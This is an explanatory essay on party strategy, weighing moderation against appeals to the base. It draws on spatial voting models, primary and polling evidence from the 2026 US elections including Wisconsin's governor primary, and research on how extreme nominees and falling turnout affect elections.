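L's platform appears only in the second square, which is smallest when *x*_L = −*a*. So L's best platform is −*a* wherever R stands, as long as the result is in doubt. Likewise, R's best platform is *a*. The gap between the platforms is as wide as the range in which the median voter might be, so the parties meet when that range shrinks to nothing. If *a* is more than 1, each party stays at its ideal, since it has no reason to go beyond it.

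The table shows L's choices when *a* is 0.2 and R stands at 0.2.

| L's platform | L's chance of winning | Distance from L's ideal if L wins | Expected distance from L's ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 25% | 0.6 | 1.05 |
| −0.2 | 50% | 0.8 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 75% | 1.0 | 1.05 |

L could have a 75% chance of winning by moving to the centre if R stayed put, but it prefers an even chance of enacting a policy it likes better. If L also values office for its own sake, it moves towards the centre. When holding office is worth as much to each party as bringing policy 0.2 closer to its ideal, the platforms are −0.1 and 0.1. When office is worth 0.4, both parties go to the centre.

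Lindvall, Rueda and Zhai point out in *When Parties Move to the Middle* that Calvert took his results as support for Downs, because parties with weak policy goals or little uncertainty stay close together. The economist John Roemer later treated the gap between parties as a normal feature of democratic politics. Both views fit the example, in which the gap is small if *a* is small.

The model also implies that even a party that wants policy as far left as possible should moderate to some extent. Rodríguez and Zambrano give an example on a line from 0 (left) to 1 (right), with the median voter most likely to be near 0.5 and the right party at 0.6. By their formula, a left party at 0 has an 18% chance of winning, and policy will on average be 0.492. If the left party moves to 0.2, its chance rises to 32% and average policy moves further left, to 0.472.

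This advice assumes that voters believe the party's promises. Rodríguez and Zambrano conclude that when a party stays so extreme that moderating would bring average policy closer to its ideal, it probably cannot credibly promise to moderate.

### When a gap between the parties helps voters

In 1950, a committee of the American Political Science Association called for "responsible" parties that would give voters a proper choice. Bernhardt, Duggan and Squintani (2009) asked in *The Case for Responsible Parties* whether voters gain from such a choice. Voters don't gain if the parties know where the median voter is, because any two platforms on opposite sides of her leave a majority worse off than if both parties stood at her position.

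Separate platforms can serve the median voter better if voters' views may shift after the parties have chosen their positions, for example because of a recession or a terrorist attack. Suppose the median voter will end up at either −1 or 1, with equal probability. If both parties stand at 0, policy will be 1 away from her in either case. If they stand at −1 and 1, voters will elect the party at her new position, and policy will match her view.

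Voters far from the median can also gain when the parties stay apart. Suppose a voter is always 2 to the right of the median voter. With the parties at −1 and 1, policy is always 2 away from her. With both at 0, it is either 1 or 3 away. The average distance is the same, but she prefers a certain 2 if her dissatisfaction grows more than proportionately with distance.

A gap that is too wide can still harm voters. If a voter's loss is the square of her distance from the winning platform, the platform on each side that is best for voters is the average position of the median voter when she is on that side. In the earlier example, with *a* at 0.2, these platforms are −0.1 and 0.1. The parties choose −0.2 and 0.2, just far enough apart to cancel the whole benefit of having a choice. If office were worth 0.2 to them, they would choose −0.1 and 0.1. Bernhardt and colleagues suggest that higher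 rewards for holding office could restrain very ideological parties in this way.

If the parties' losses also rise with the square of the distance between policy and their ideals, their platforms are at about −0.17 and 0.17, and voters gain. Moving the parties' ideals from 1 to 2 units from the centre shifts the platforms only to −0.18 and 0.18. Bernhardt and colleagues prove that, however extreme the parties become, the gap between their platforms cannot exceed a limit set by the uncertainty. They expect wider gaps where polls are less accurate, campaigns are longer or office is less rewarding.

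This limit makes it hard to explain a large gap by uncertainty alone. In surveys from the American presidential election years between 1980 and 1996, the median voter's position on a seven-point scale had a standard deviation of only 0.14. If the parties' uncertainty followed a bell curve with that standard deviation, the gap could be at most about 0.35 points. In Adams and colleagues' example on the same scale, the average Democrat and the average Republican were 2 points apart. Bernhardt and colleagues suggest that people may place themselves relative to everyone else, in which case the surveys would miss a shift by the whole electorate, but they cannot show how large such shifts are.

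### Could the parties agree to be extreme?

The blog Astral Codex Ten suggests that the two parties could also tacitly agree to ignore the median voter. Suppose the Democrats want more money for schools, the Republicans want more for the military, and the median voter wants neither. Each party has a 50% chance of winning whether both drop their unpopular goals or both keep them.

On a single left–right line, such a deal would not help the parties. With platforms at −1 and 1, L gets its ideal policy half the time and one that is 2 away the other half. Its expected distance from its ideal is 1, the same as if both parties stood at 0, and L is worse off if its dislike of a policy grows faster than the distance. The deal helps the parties only if each wants its own goal more than it objects to its rival's, as may be true of schools and the military.

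Even then, each party has a reason to break the deal. Suppose each wants an extra $10 billion for its cause, and the median voter dislikes both kinds of spending equally. If both promise $10 billion, each has an even chance of winning and gets $5 billion on average. But if the Democrats promise $9 billion, they are certain to win and get $9 billion. The Republicans would then do better to promise $8 billion, and so on down to nothing. If the parties were unsure where the median voter stood, they would stop before reaching that point. In a single election, nothing prevents this undercutting, because the rival has no later election in which to punish it.

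The deal can last when the same parties compete in repeated elections. A party that breaks it gets almost $10 billion now but nothing afterwards if its rival stops cooperating for good, while a party that keeps it gets an average of $5 billion at every election. A party should therefore keep the deal if it cares at least half as much about each election as about the one before. A leader who will lose their job after a defeat is unlikely to care that much about later elections.

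The blog's author doubts that parties literally collude, but suggests that when one party picks an extreme candidate, the other uses part of its advantage to become somewhat more extreme too and keeps the rest as a better chance of winning. In the Wittman–Calvert model, however, Rodríguez and Zambrano prove that under standard assumptions a party never responds to a more extreme rival by becoming more extreme itself. Losing to an extreme rival is worse, so winning matters more. For example, if *a* is 0.2, each party's loss is the square of the distance between the winning platform and its ideal policy, and R moves from 0.17 to 0.40, then L's best platform moves inwards from −0.17 to −0.12.

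Astral Codex Ten also notes that recent presidential elections have been very close. This doesn't help settle the question, because elections would be close whether the two parties were at the median or equally far from it.

### Why identical parties might separate

Parties may stay apart even if they have no policy goals and neither has an advantage over the other. Bonomi's *Divide and Diverge* (2026) starts from the premise that a party gives the first posts it wins to its most valuable people. A small share of power is therefore worth a lot to the party, while turning a victory into a landslide adds little.

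In Bonomi's model, the parties choose their platforms before a scandal or economic news makes one of them more popular with all voters. If their platforms are the same, every voter then prefers the more popular party, which takes all the power. If the platforms differ, some voters stay with the less popular party because they like its policies better.

Suppose half the voters are at 0 and half at 1, and each voter's dislike of a platform equals the square of its distance from them. A party values full power at 1, half of it at 0.7, and none at 0. If both parties stand at 0.5, each has an even chance of full power or none, which is worth 0.5. Each party does better by giving more weight to one of the blocs, because the first bloc it wins adds 0.7 to the value of its power and the second adds only 0.3. With these weights, the equilibrium platforms are 0.3 and 0.7.

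Suppose also that the swing in popularity is equally likely to be anywhere between −2 and 2, in the same units as voters' losses. Each party then has a 40% chance of all the power, a 40% chance of none and a 20% chance of half, which is worth 0.54. Neither party wins more votes on average, but each has some protection against a rout. In *The Race to the Base*, by contrast, a seat-seeking party moved back towards its supporters because it expected to lose.

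Both parties also gain if voters become more divided. If the left bloc moves from 0 to −0.2, the platforms move to 0.16 and 0.64, and the value to each party rises to about 0.56. The left bloc now likes the right-wing party less, but that party still gains because the left-wing party has followed the bloc and moved further from the right-wing party's supporters. Bonomi argues that rival parties therefore share an interest in dividing voters further.

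Voters lose from this gap because a scandal can move policy from 0.3 to 0.7 even though what voters want hasn't changed. In Bernhardt and colleagues' example, events did change what voters wanted, and having two different parties helped them get it.

Parties have less reason to stay apart when a majority brings nearly all the power. Suppose 40% of voters are at 0, 20% at 0.5 and 40% at 1. If winning 40% of the vote is worth 0.55 to a party and winning 60% is worth 0.75, the platforms are 0.35 and 0.65. If those results are worth 0.10 and 0.95, the middle bloc decides almost everything, and the platforms are 0.475 and 0.525. In an earlier draft, Bonomi suggests that giving the majority more power could reduce polarisation for this reason. This argument for separation therefore fits a legislature where minorities have influence better than a contest for a single office.

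Bonomi also finds that the gap shrinks, and eventually disappears, as changes in popularity vary more from voter to voter. Survey evidence from 2024 shows that the main line of disagreement among American voters closely matched the differences they saw between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. But parties with real policy goals could produce the same match, so the match does not show that parties separate to insure themselves.

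### Do parties follow the median when they can see it?

Lindvall and colleagues tested the role of uncertainty in twenty rich democracies, using more than 290 national elections between 1965 and 2018. They placed the main left-wing and right-wing parties on a scale from 0 to 100 according to their manifestos. They estimated what each party could have learned about the median voter from the previous election, assuming everyone had voted for the nearest party.

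Under this assumption, the median voter is somewhere in the stretch of the line that one party won. The parties can be more certain of her position if many votes come from a narrow stretch. For example, if a centre party between two others wins 40% of the vote instead of 20%, and no platform changes, the parties have clearer evidence that the median voter is near the centre.

Lindvall and colleagues found that when certainty was fairly high, a 10-point shift to the right in the estimated median was followed by a shift of just over 3 points in the average position of the two main parties. Parties that had been far from the median also tended to move towards it at the next election. Neither pattern appeared when certainty was low.

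The gap between the main parties also narrowed when certainty was higher, but only slightly. A 10-point rise in certainty, about the size of the US rise between the 2004 and 2008 elections, was associated with a 1-point narrowing.

This result could partly come from how Lindvall and colleagues measure certainty. Parties that stand close together win narrower stretches of the line, which raises measured certainty, and parties that were close at one election are likely to be close at the next. But controlling for the previous gap between the parties only lowers the estimate from 1 point to 0.9. The main findings also hold in a larger sample of 34 countries.

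Lindvall and colleagues conclude that party leaders put their own policy goals first when they are unsure what voters want. But their data cannot rule out the simpler explanation that leaders who want only votes keep their old platform when the last election gave them no clear reason to change it.

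## How can primaries, activists and polls mislead a party about voters?

Advocates of appealing to the base often judge what voters want from the party's activists and its primaries, the elections in which American parties choose their nominees. Advocates of moving to the centre look at opinion polls. Activists, primaries and polls are all proxies for how the whole electorate will vote, and a party can do well by any of them and still lose the election.

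### Why activists differ from other supporters

The political scientist John D. May argued in 1973 that a party's mid-level activists hold more extreme views than its leaders or its voters. Leaders need to win elections to keep their careers, and most voters care little about ideology. The volunteers and local officers in between usually give their free time because they believe in a cause. If May is right, a leader who judges the party's voters by the mood of its meetings will think they are further from the centre than they are.

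John Aldrich's *A Downsian Spatial Model with Party Activism* (1983) explains how activists can end up differing from voters without anyone planning it. Each citizen decides whether to become active in a party by comparing her views with those of the people already active in it. In a simple version, citizens are spread evenly along a left-right scale from 0 to 1. A citizen becomes active in the left party only if its activists are, on average, closer to her than the right party's activists by at least *c*, the effort of taking part.

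If the two parties mirror each other, everyone to the left of (1 − *c*)/2 joins the left party, and its average activist is at (1 − *c*)/4. When joining takes no effort (*c* = 0), that average is 0.25, the same as the average voter on the left. When *c* is 0.5, it is 0.125. If the left party's activists move further left, those nearest the centre may feel less at home and quit, which moves the average further left again.

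The evidence for May's claim is mixed. Pippa Norris found in 1995 that British party leaders were on average more ideological than both their activists and their voters. Activists don't always prefer the most radical candidate either. In a straw poll for governor at the Wisconsin Democrats' convention in June 2026, delegates put Lieutenant Governor Sara Rodriguez ahead of the democratic socialist Francesca Hong (FOX6, *Wisconsin governor race; Rodriguez leads Democratic straw poll*, 2026).

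### Loyalty as a test for nomination

In *A Theory of Political Parties* (2012), Kathleen Bawn and colleagues describe a party as a coalition of interest groups and activists who each want particular policies. These groups screen candidates, agree on one who seems committed to their demands, and supply endorsements, money and volunteers to help that candidate win the primary.

The groups can do this because most voters pay little attention to politics. Bawn and colleagues use the term "electoral blind spot" for the range of positions that voters will not notice or punish. If the median is at 0.5 and voters overlook any platform within 0.1 of it, groups on the left will want a nominee at 0.4. Groups that overestimate the blind spot may choose a nominee who loses.

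No group can observe in advance how a candidate will behave in office, so it must judge her loyalty by her record and promises. A promise that most voters like is weak evidence, because an opportunist would make it too. An unpopular promise is more convincing because it loses her votes. A test of loyalty can therefore favour the positions that most hurt a candidate in the general election. As Goodhart's law suggests, ambitious candidates will also learn to pass the test.

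### When the primary rewards a different position

Suppose voters are evenly spread from 0 to 1, and everyone to the left of 0.5 votes in the left party's primary. The right party's nominee is at 0.6. Two candidates seek the left party's nomination, and everyone votes for the nearer candidate in both elections.

| Candidate's position | Share of the primary vote | Share of the general election vote if nominated |
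|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 70% | 42.5% |
| 0.45 | 30% | 52.5% |

The candidate at 0.25 is at the median of the primary electorate and wins the nomination easily, but loses the general election by 15 points. The other candidate would have won it by 5. If supporters to the left of 0.25 are twice as likely as other supporters to vote in the primary, the primary electorate's median moves left to about 0.19.

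Primary voters can also think ahead. If they knew these results for certain, all of them would choose the candidate at 0.45, because the alternative is a government at 0.6. In practice they have to guess. Let *q* be the chance that the candidate at 0.25 would win the general election, and *r* the chance that the candidate at 0.45 would. For a voter at 0.25 or further left, a government at 0.25 is 0.35 closer to her than one at 0.6, and a government at 0.45 is 0.15 closer. She should choose the moderate only if

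0.15*r* > 0.35*q*,

which means that the moderate must be more than two and a third times as likely to win. Half of the primary electorate is in her position, so this condition decides the nomination. If the moderate has a 70% chance, the result depends on whether the other candidate's chance is above or below 30%. A poll that is wrong by a few points can change the nominee.

In 2010, Delaware's Republican primary voters chose Christine O'Donnell for the Senate over a moderate congressman. The state party chairman called her "unhinged", according to Brookings' *How factional primaries could turn a Democratic wave into a trickle*, and she lost the general election.

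A nominee can try to move back towards the centre after the primary. But if the candidate at 0.25 moves to 0.45 and voters believe only half of the move, they place her at 0.35 and she still loses by 5 points. Kamarck, Mahtani and Kraemer (2026), in *Democratic socialist candidates show gains but limited reach in 2026*, describe progressive nominees trying to remove their more left-wing statements from social media. After beating a sitting congressman in New York, one of them, Darializa Avila Chevalier, deleted posts that praised communism. Kamarck and colleagues expected Republicans to keep quoting such statements anyway.

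### What primary voters and donors want

Surveys differ on how much primary voters care about winning. In a March 2026 NBC News poll, 56% of Democratic and 70% of Republican primary voters preferred a candidate who shared their views to one with the best chance in November (Political Bytes, *Primary Voters Prioritize Ideology Over Electability As Parties Receive Low Marks*, 2026). But in Wisconsin that July, 80% of Democratic primary voters said it was extremely or very important to nominate someone who could beat the Republican (Franklin, *Marquette Law Poll Memo*, 2026). The same voter can give both answers, especially if she believes her favourite can win.

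The Liberal Patriot's *Whither the Democratic Primary Electorate* describes a survey in which 55% of Democratic primary voters, and 42% of the moderates among them, wanted the party to become more liberal. Primary voters are therefore divided, and a party that treats "the base" as a single bloc will misjudge many of its own supporters.

Donors may also pull candidates away from the centre. Michael Barber found in 2016 that American states with higher limits on individual contributions had more polarised legislators, while those with higher limits for political action committees had more moderate ones. We can infer little about small donors from this, because their gifts are well below any limit. Candidates can now raise small sums online from supporters across the country, most of whom cannot vote in the contest. Brookings' *Democratic insurgents are winning on economics, not culture* (2026)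 credits national donor networks with helping some of that year's challengers win.

Brookings' *What we know about the 2024 Democratic and Republican parties* notes that very few primary challenges to sitting members of Congress succeed, but that members worry about them and adapt in advance. Counting defeated incumbents therefore misses part of the effect of primaries.

### The Democratic primaries of 2026

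In August 2026 the progressive Abdul El-Sayed won the Democratic Senate nomination in Michigan, a swing state. NOTUS's *Michigan Hands the Democratic Establishment Another Brutal Loss* (2026) called 2026 the year the party's establishment lost control of its primaries. Kamarck and Muchnick's *Electability over ideology* (2026) drew nearly the opposite lesson, as its title suggests.

Kamarck and colleagues counted 282 candidates endorsed by chapters of the Democratic Socialists of America (DSA), a left-wing organisation that works largely inside the Democratic Party. Those running for Congress or statewide office won fewer than half of their primaries. Only ten of them won in places less than 10 points more Democratic than the country as a whole. The count is a rough measure of ideology because some chapters endorse ordinary Democrats. It also leaves out El-Sayed, whom no chapter endorsed.

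*The Center-Left Outperformed Progressives in House Primaries* (Holtz, 2026) reports that non-incumbents endorsed only by progressive groups won 22 of 49 nominations (45%), while candidates backed by centre-left groups won 90% of the time. Its publisher, Third Way, is a centre-left group that opposes the party's left and so has an interest in the result. FiftyPlusOne (2026) found a higher rate for progressives, with 28 of 51 progressive-backed newcomers (55%) winning by the end of June. That rate was in line with earlier years, but more progressives were running, so more of them won.

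Third Way's two win rates are hard to compare because progressive groups often backed challengers to sitting members, who rarely lose, and a group can raise its rate by endorsing candidates who were likely to win anyway. The partisan lean of the seats is more informative. The progressive nominees ran in districts that Kamala Harris won by an average of 26 points in 2024, and the centre-left nominees ran in districts that Donald Trump won by an average of 2 points. In the 37 Republican-leaning seats that the party most wanted to gain, 29 nominees had only centre-left endorsements and two had only progressive ones.

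Primaries seem to have moved nominees to the left mainly in safe seats. This could mean that primary voters in competitive seats were thinking ahead to the general election, or that few progressives ran there. El-Sayed's primary victory is an important exception, and he went on to win the seat by seven points, as Political Wire's *The Electability Debate Did Not Die with Blue Wave* (2026) notes.

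It is also unclear whether voters who rejected incumbents wanted a more left-wing platform. In Slow Boring's *The invisible faction that dominates the Democratic Party*, Matthew Yglesias, a writer who favours moderation, points out that many of the defeated House members already supported positions such as government health insurance for everyone. In Connecticut, 78-year-old John Larson lost a contest that was largely about his age. A project to elect young Democrats who were not left-wing helped his opponent, according to Semafor's *Four takeaways from a huge primary Tuesday*.

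Noel (2026), in *Shaping the Party's Program in the Primaries*, also objects to treating the contests as a fight between left and centre. Noel, who worked with Bawn on the theory of parties as coalitions, lists divisions over economics, cultural issues, the age of the leadership and how hard to confront Trump. He argues that a coalition needs a way to set its priorities, and that primaries do this in the United States. On that view, a primary is useful to a party even though it predicts the general election poorly.

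### Popularism and message testing

Popularism is the advice to talk about the party's popular positions and keep quiet about its unpopular ones. The data analyst David Shor and Yglesias recommended it to Democrats in the early 2020s. Shor argued that people who work on campaigns are younger, better educated and more left-wing than the voters they need, so they should trust polls over their instincts. A party may be able to follow this advice without changing any of its positions.

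Polls can also correct a party's view of voters. The Danish centre-right party Venstre came within one seat of power in 1998. Claus Hjort Frederiksen, its party secretary, later recalled that the party's polls had found many voters who agreed that work should pay but feared what Venstre would do to them if they became ill or unemployed. Venstre replaced its plans for large tax cuts with a promise not to raise taxes, and took office after the 2001 election.

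The share of people who support a policy is only a proxy for the votes it brings. Suppose 60% of voters like a policy and 40% dislike it. If 5% of those who like it would switch to the party because of it, the party gains 3% of the electorate. If 10% of those who dislike it would switch away, the party loses 4%. The party loses a net 1% of the electorate by adopting a popular policy, because the policy's opponents care more about it than its supporters do.

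Campaigns therefore also test messages directly. They randomly divide people into groups, show one group something unrelated to politics and each of the others a different advertisement, and then ask everyone how they would vote. If the groups are large enough, a difference between them is probably due to the advertisement. But the best-scoring advertisement tends to look more effective than it is, because chance helps determine which one scores best. Suppose a campaign shows 20 advertisements to 2,000 people each, and every one actually raises support by one point. On average, the best-scoring one will appear to raise it by about three points.

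In *Bringing a Survey to a Gun Fight*, the campaign consultant Shenker-Osorio argues that even accurate message tests measure the wrong thing. People in a test have to pay attention, see the message once and hear no reply from the other side. In a real campaign, most people try to avoid political advertisements, and opponents answer them. She gives the example of the 2004 attacks on John Kerry's military record, which tested badly at first but damaged him after constant repetition. She uses such tests to decide how to argue for a position, but not which position to hold.

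She also argues that this approach neglects the base, even though loyal supporters repeat a party's message to friends and relatives, and voters trust friends more than candidates. A message that offends nobody in a test may be too bland for supporters to want to repeat.

Shenker-Osorio's main case is Proposition 8, the 2008 ballot measure that banned same-sex marriage in California. The campaign against the ban left gay and lesbian couples out of its advertisements because its research had found that such images did not persuade people, and it lost. Campaigners later put couples and families at the centre of their message, and support for same-sex marriage grew. But opinion was changing for many reasons, and one defeat does not prove that different advertisements would have won. She also chooses her examples from messages that succeeded, though many others must have tested badly and then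 failed.

Public opinion can also shift while a party is avoiding a subject. The political scientists Bonica and Grumbach point out that Yglesias advised Democrats throughout 2025 not to talk about immigration, and they say the public's view of it turned dramatically that year. A poll taken in January was a poor guide to what the party could gain by arguing its case until December. Another contributor to the same Boston Review forum adds that voters' opinions are less coherent, and predict votes less well, than the polling model assumes.

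### Is the median voter theorem a "clarity trap"?

Farrell's 2026 essay in Programmable Mutter extends this complaint from polls to the median voter theorem behind them. He borrows the term "clarity trap" from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who uses it for a belief system that explains the world in a satisfying way while hiding evidence of its own errors. Farrell thinks the theorem has become one for moderate Democrats. It treats voters' views as fixed, so a party can only adapt to them. When Democrats lose, believers conclude that the party was not moderate enough, so no defeat can count as evidence against the advice.

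Farrell argues that this also discourages experiments. A party that makes only small changes, guided by what worked before, may settle on a strategy that is better than any similar one but much worse than one it has never tried. His remedy is for moderates to treat polls as one tool among several, rebuild local party organisations and spend more time talking to people who disagree with them, rather than to move left.

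Steven Taylor's reply in Outside the Beltway applies the argument to popularism and to consultants who rely on polls. The best answer to Farrell, which he partly accepts, is that the median voter theorem stops politicians from imagining the public they would like to have. Without polls, each faction can claim that a silent majority is waiting for its platform.

The base strategy can be a clarity trap too, because its believers can explain any defeat by saying that the party was not bold enough. The claim that moderation wins votes is easier to test than Farrell's description suggests, because researchers can compare moderate candidates with more extreme ones. Farrell is impatient with disputes over whether moderation is worth half a point, one point or two points of vote share, but even one point can decide a close race. A party that experiments will also need some way besides elections to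 tell which experiments worked, because elections are too rare to rely on alone.

### Polls as weapons in Wisconsin

Campaigns also publish polls to influence donors, rivals and voters. In the final weeks of the 2026 Democratic primary for governor of Wisconsin, polls consistently showed Hong ahead. Her main rivals were Mandela Barnes, a former lieutenant governor, and David Crowley, the centre-left head of Milwaukee County's government. Crowley had quit in July and endorsed Rodriguez, but he returned with Governor Tony Evers's backing when Rodriguez withdrew over a campaign finance scandal, according to PBS's *Fueled by national movement, democratic socialist shakes up Wisconsin's governor's race*.

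*Polls show Hong leading with almost half of voters undecided* (Spears, 2026) compares the polls that three of Hong's rivals released themselves in July.

| Campaign that released the poll | Hong | Barnes | Crowley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowley | 35% | 15% | 14% |
| Barnes | 39% | 26% | 11% |
| Kelda Roys, a state senator | 29% | 21% | 11% |

Barnes and Crowley each did best in their own campaign's poll. Two of the campaigns also asked people again after giving them information about the candidates, and Crowley rose from 14% to 22% and Roys from 7% to 21%. These higher figures come from people who had just heard what a campaign chose to tell them, and few voters on election day are in that position.

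The candidates also argued over who could beat the Republican, Tom Tiffany. A poll by Marquette University's law school had Barnes leading Tiffany 44% to 40% and Hong trailing him 40% to 43%. Barnes cited the poll to claim that only he could win. Hong's campaign pointed out that she was level with Tiffany among likely voters. Republican groups spent more than $2 million on advertisements that seemed designed to help Hong, presumably because they thought she would be easier to beat.

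In late July the polling group State Navigate gave Hong a 29-point lead and called her front-runner position "cemented". Two liberal groups had paid for the poll, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Hong Leads Democratic Primary for Governor Once Again in New Marquette Poll* (2026). Barnes withdrew two weeks before the vote, saying it was clear who the nominee would be. On the morning of the primary, a betting market gave Crowley a 3.6% chance of winning, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why polling chaos could create big problems for American politics* (2026). Crowley won by 39.8% to 39.3%, or about 4,000 votes.

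The polls had measured Hong's own support quite well. Marquette's last poll had her at 38%, Barnes at 16% and Crowley at 7%, with 34% undecided. Franklin, who runs the Marquette poll, concludes that late deciders went overwhelmingly to Crowley. The age figures in Marquette Today (2026) had been a warning, because Hong had 66% of voters under 30 but only 14% of those aged 60 or over, and 46% of the older group were undecided.

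The polls may have helped to defeat Hong. State Navigate's founder told Axios (*Pollsters missed again in Wisconsin. Here's why*, 2026) that its last poll had received more than 10,000 visits from in and around Wisconsin. He suspected that many of the visitors were opponents of Hong deciding which rival to support. Her lead also helped persuade Barnes to leave the race, so he and Crowley did not split the vote against her. Crowley won by half a point, and could hardly have done so if Barnes had kept even a few per cent of that vote. Other things changed in those weeks too. Evers campaigned with Crowley, Hong struggled in an interview to explain an old post about cancelling Thanksgiving, and she had no television advertisements in the final days.

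Even private polls were little help. Crowley's pollster had him nearly 20 points behind in the days before the vote. NOTUS's *Wisconsin Democrats Doubt a Progressive's Prospects After Michigan Results* reported that his team was telling supporters the race was close, because El-Sayed had just won Michigan's primary by one point after leading by double digits in the polls.

The Philadelphia Inquirer describes similar problems in other states. In Maine, donations to Governor Janet Mills dried up because of her low poll numbers, and she suspended her Senate campaign weeks before the primary. A website invented polls of three races, including Wisconsin's, and the mayor of Los Angeles publicised one of them because it showed her ahead. A pollster in Florida admitted moving some respondents from one candidate to another because the original result did not fit its view of the race.

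Crowley beat Tiffany in November (CBS News, *Democrat David Crowley wins Wisconsin governor's race, defeating Trump ally Tom Tiffany*, 2026). It is much harder to say whether Hong would have lost, since she trailed by three points among all registered voters in the July poll but was level among those most likely to vote.

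## Do extreme candidates bring out the base?

Advocates of a base strategy often claim that a bolder platform brings out enough extra supporters to make up for the swing voters it loses. After the 2014 midterms, a writer on the left-wing site Daily Kos argued that Democrats win when they "fire up and turn out our base". *Who Punishes Extremist Nominees?* (Hall and Thompson, 2018) tested this claim on US House elections from 2006 to 2014. It found that extreme nominees mainly brought out the other party's voters, but in 2025 Hall and Thompson warned readers not to rely on that result.

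### Comparing close primaries

Districts that nominate extreme candidates differ from other districts in many ways, so a simple comparison would reveal little. Hall and Thompson therefore used a regression discontinuity design, comparing districts where the more extreme candidate narrowly won the primary with districts where the more moderate one did. If luck decides such close primaries, the two groups of districts should otherwise be alike, and any difference in the general election should come from the nominee.

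Many candidates have never served in Congress and so have no voting record there, so Hall and Thompson judged their ideology by their donors. They gave each donor a score based on the voting records of the sitting members she had supported, and each candidate a score based on her donors. Among sitting members, these scores matched voting records fairly well, with correlations of 0.61 for Democrats and 0.53 for Republicans. Hall and Thompson kept only the primaries in which the top two candidates' scores were at least as far apart as in the median contest.

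They measured turnout with a large survey whose organisers had checked official records to see who voted. The table shows the estimated effect of nominating the more extreme candidate, after a small data correction that Hall and Thompson (2025) published under the same title.

| Outcome in the general election | Estimated effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The party's supporters as a share of all partisans who voted | −8 to −11 |
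| Turnout among the party's own supporters | +1 to +7 |
| Turnout among the other party's supporters | +7 to +8 |

The party's share of the vote fell by a similar amount, 7 to 15 points. Hall and Thompson concluded that extreme nominees lost mostly because of who turned out, and that few voters needed to switch sides. But only the fall in the party's share of turnout was clearly different from zero. The estimates for the two turnout rates had standard errors of 5 to 7 points, too large to show that turnout had changed more on one side than the other.

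The extreme and moderate candidates in this design may also differ in experience or campaign style, so the estimates do not show what would happen if the same candidate changed position.

### Why the other side might respond more

Hall and Thompson explain the pattern by supposing that voters mind each further step away from their views more than the last. Suppose the left party's candidate is at 0.4 and the right party's at 0.6, and a voter's dislike of a candidate is the square of the distance between them. A left-wing voter at 0.2 and a right-wing voter at 0.8 each see a difference of 0.12 between the candidates. If the right party nominates someone at 0.8 instead, the difference grows to 0.16 for the right-wing voter and 0.32 for the left-wing voter, so the left-wing voter's reason to vote grows five times as much. If dislike rose in proportion to distance, both voters would react equally.

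In Adams and colleagues' model, by contrast, people abstain when even the closest candidate is too far from their views (alienation), so an extreme opponent does little to bring them out. The base strategy works much better if people stay home for this reason.

Parties may also work harder for moderate nominees. Hall and Thompson found effects of similar size in presidential years, when most people decide whether to vote based on the presidential race. They took this as a sign that party leaders and donors were putting more effort into moderates' campaigns.

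### The flaw in the comparison

The two groups of districts were not alike. After the political scientist Adam Bonica alerted them to the problem, Hall and Thompson (2025), in *Revising ‘Who Punishes Extremist Nominees?’*, checked how each party had done in the previous presidential election. The party's vote had been about 6 to 12 points lower where the extreme candidate narrowly won the primary than where that candidate narrowly lost. Hall and Thompson had earlier checked past House votes but not presidential votes, which were harder to collect by district. Their sample had only about 110 close primaries, too few for such differences to even out.

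Controlling for the past presidential vote and the year of the election shrank the estimated fall in the party's share of turnout from 8–11 points to 1–2. With standard errors of 2 to 3 points, the true effect could be a loss of about five points or a small gain. Hall and Thompson wrote that the evidence for large effects in these years "should not be relied on".

Even in the original results, changes in turnout accounted for less than half of the estimated fall in the party's vote share. Suppose each party has 100 supporters in a district and 60 of them vote. If turnout rises by 3 points in one party and 7 in the other, 63 and 67 vote, and the first party's share falls only from 50% to 48.5%. The surveys also found about 12 to 16 fewer supporters of the party in districts with an extreme nominee. Hall and Thompson had suggested that extreme nominees ran weaker campaigns, but districts that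 already leaned against the party would give the same pattern.

Even after the revision, none of the estimates shows a party's own supporters turning out in much larger numbers for an extreme nominee. Hall and Thompson also understand from Bonica that extreme nominees have close to zero effect on turnout rates among registered Democrats and Republicans. A House nominee's ideology may have little effect on who votes.

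### Who stays home when turnout falls?

The base strategy also assumes that many nonvoters are unhappy supporters at the party's own end of the spectrum. Ezrow and Krause (2022), in *Voter Turnout Decline and Party Responsiveness*, found a different pattern in thirteen Western European democracies. They used surveys taken after about 40 elections. Some 48,000 respondents placed themselves on a left-right scale and said whether they had voted.

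People far from the average position were more likely to vote. When turnout rose, centrists voted at nearly the same rate as everyone else. When turnout fell, only centrists became less likely to vote, leaving their turnout 5 to 10 percentage points below that of people at the extremes. People often claim to have voted when they did not, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Ezrow and Krause then asked whether parties tried to win these people back. They compared changes in party manifestos with changes in the average voter's position over 117 elections between 1977 and 2018. They estimate that when the average voter moved one point to the right on a ten-point survey scale, parties moved about 0.3 points to the right on a manifesto scale running from roughly −4.5 to 4.6. Parties moved about 0.7 points if turnout had fallen by 5 percentage points at the previous election, and not at all if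 it had risen by 4. Falling turnout did little to increase this response among parties far from the centre or parties that had never governed.

Turnout in Germany fell to 70.8% in 2009, and the Social Democrats' vote share dropped by 11 points. The party's leaders believed that many former supporters had stayed home, and in 2013 they chose the centrist Peer Steinbrück to win those voters back. The party still finished far behind Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats.

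A party cannot assume that moving to the centre will bring centrists back. Toni Rodon's research, which Ezrow and Krause rely on, found that 48% of centrists identified with no party, compared with about a third of people on the left or right. Many centrists may therefore abstain because politics interests them less. If both parties moved to the centre, more centrists might also stay home because the parties seemed too alike.

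These countries also have several parties, so someone on the far left or far right can usually vote for a party close to her own views. An American with the same views might abstain instead. But Glaeser and colleagues found that American turnout also rises towards both ends of the spectrum.

### Changed minds or a changed electorate?

When a party gains votes between elections, some voters may have switched to it, and others may have started or stopped voting. Ballots are secret, so researchers must estimate how many people did each. American states keep voter files, which record who voted but not for whom. Pew Research Center (2025) combines these files with repeated surveys of a panel of nearly 10,000 adults, so it can follow the same people from one election to the next and check whether they voted. *What Happened in 2024* (2025), by the data firm Catalist, combines voter files with precinct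 results, census data and the firm's own polling. According to Baseballot's *What really happened in the 2024 election?*, such studies come closer to a definitive answer than exit polls do, but they take months.

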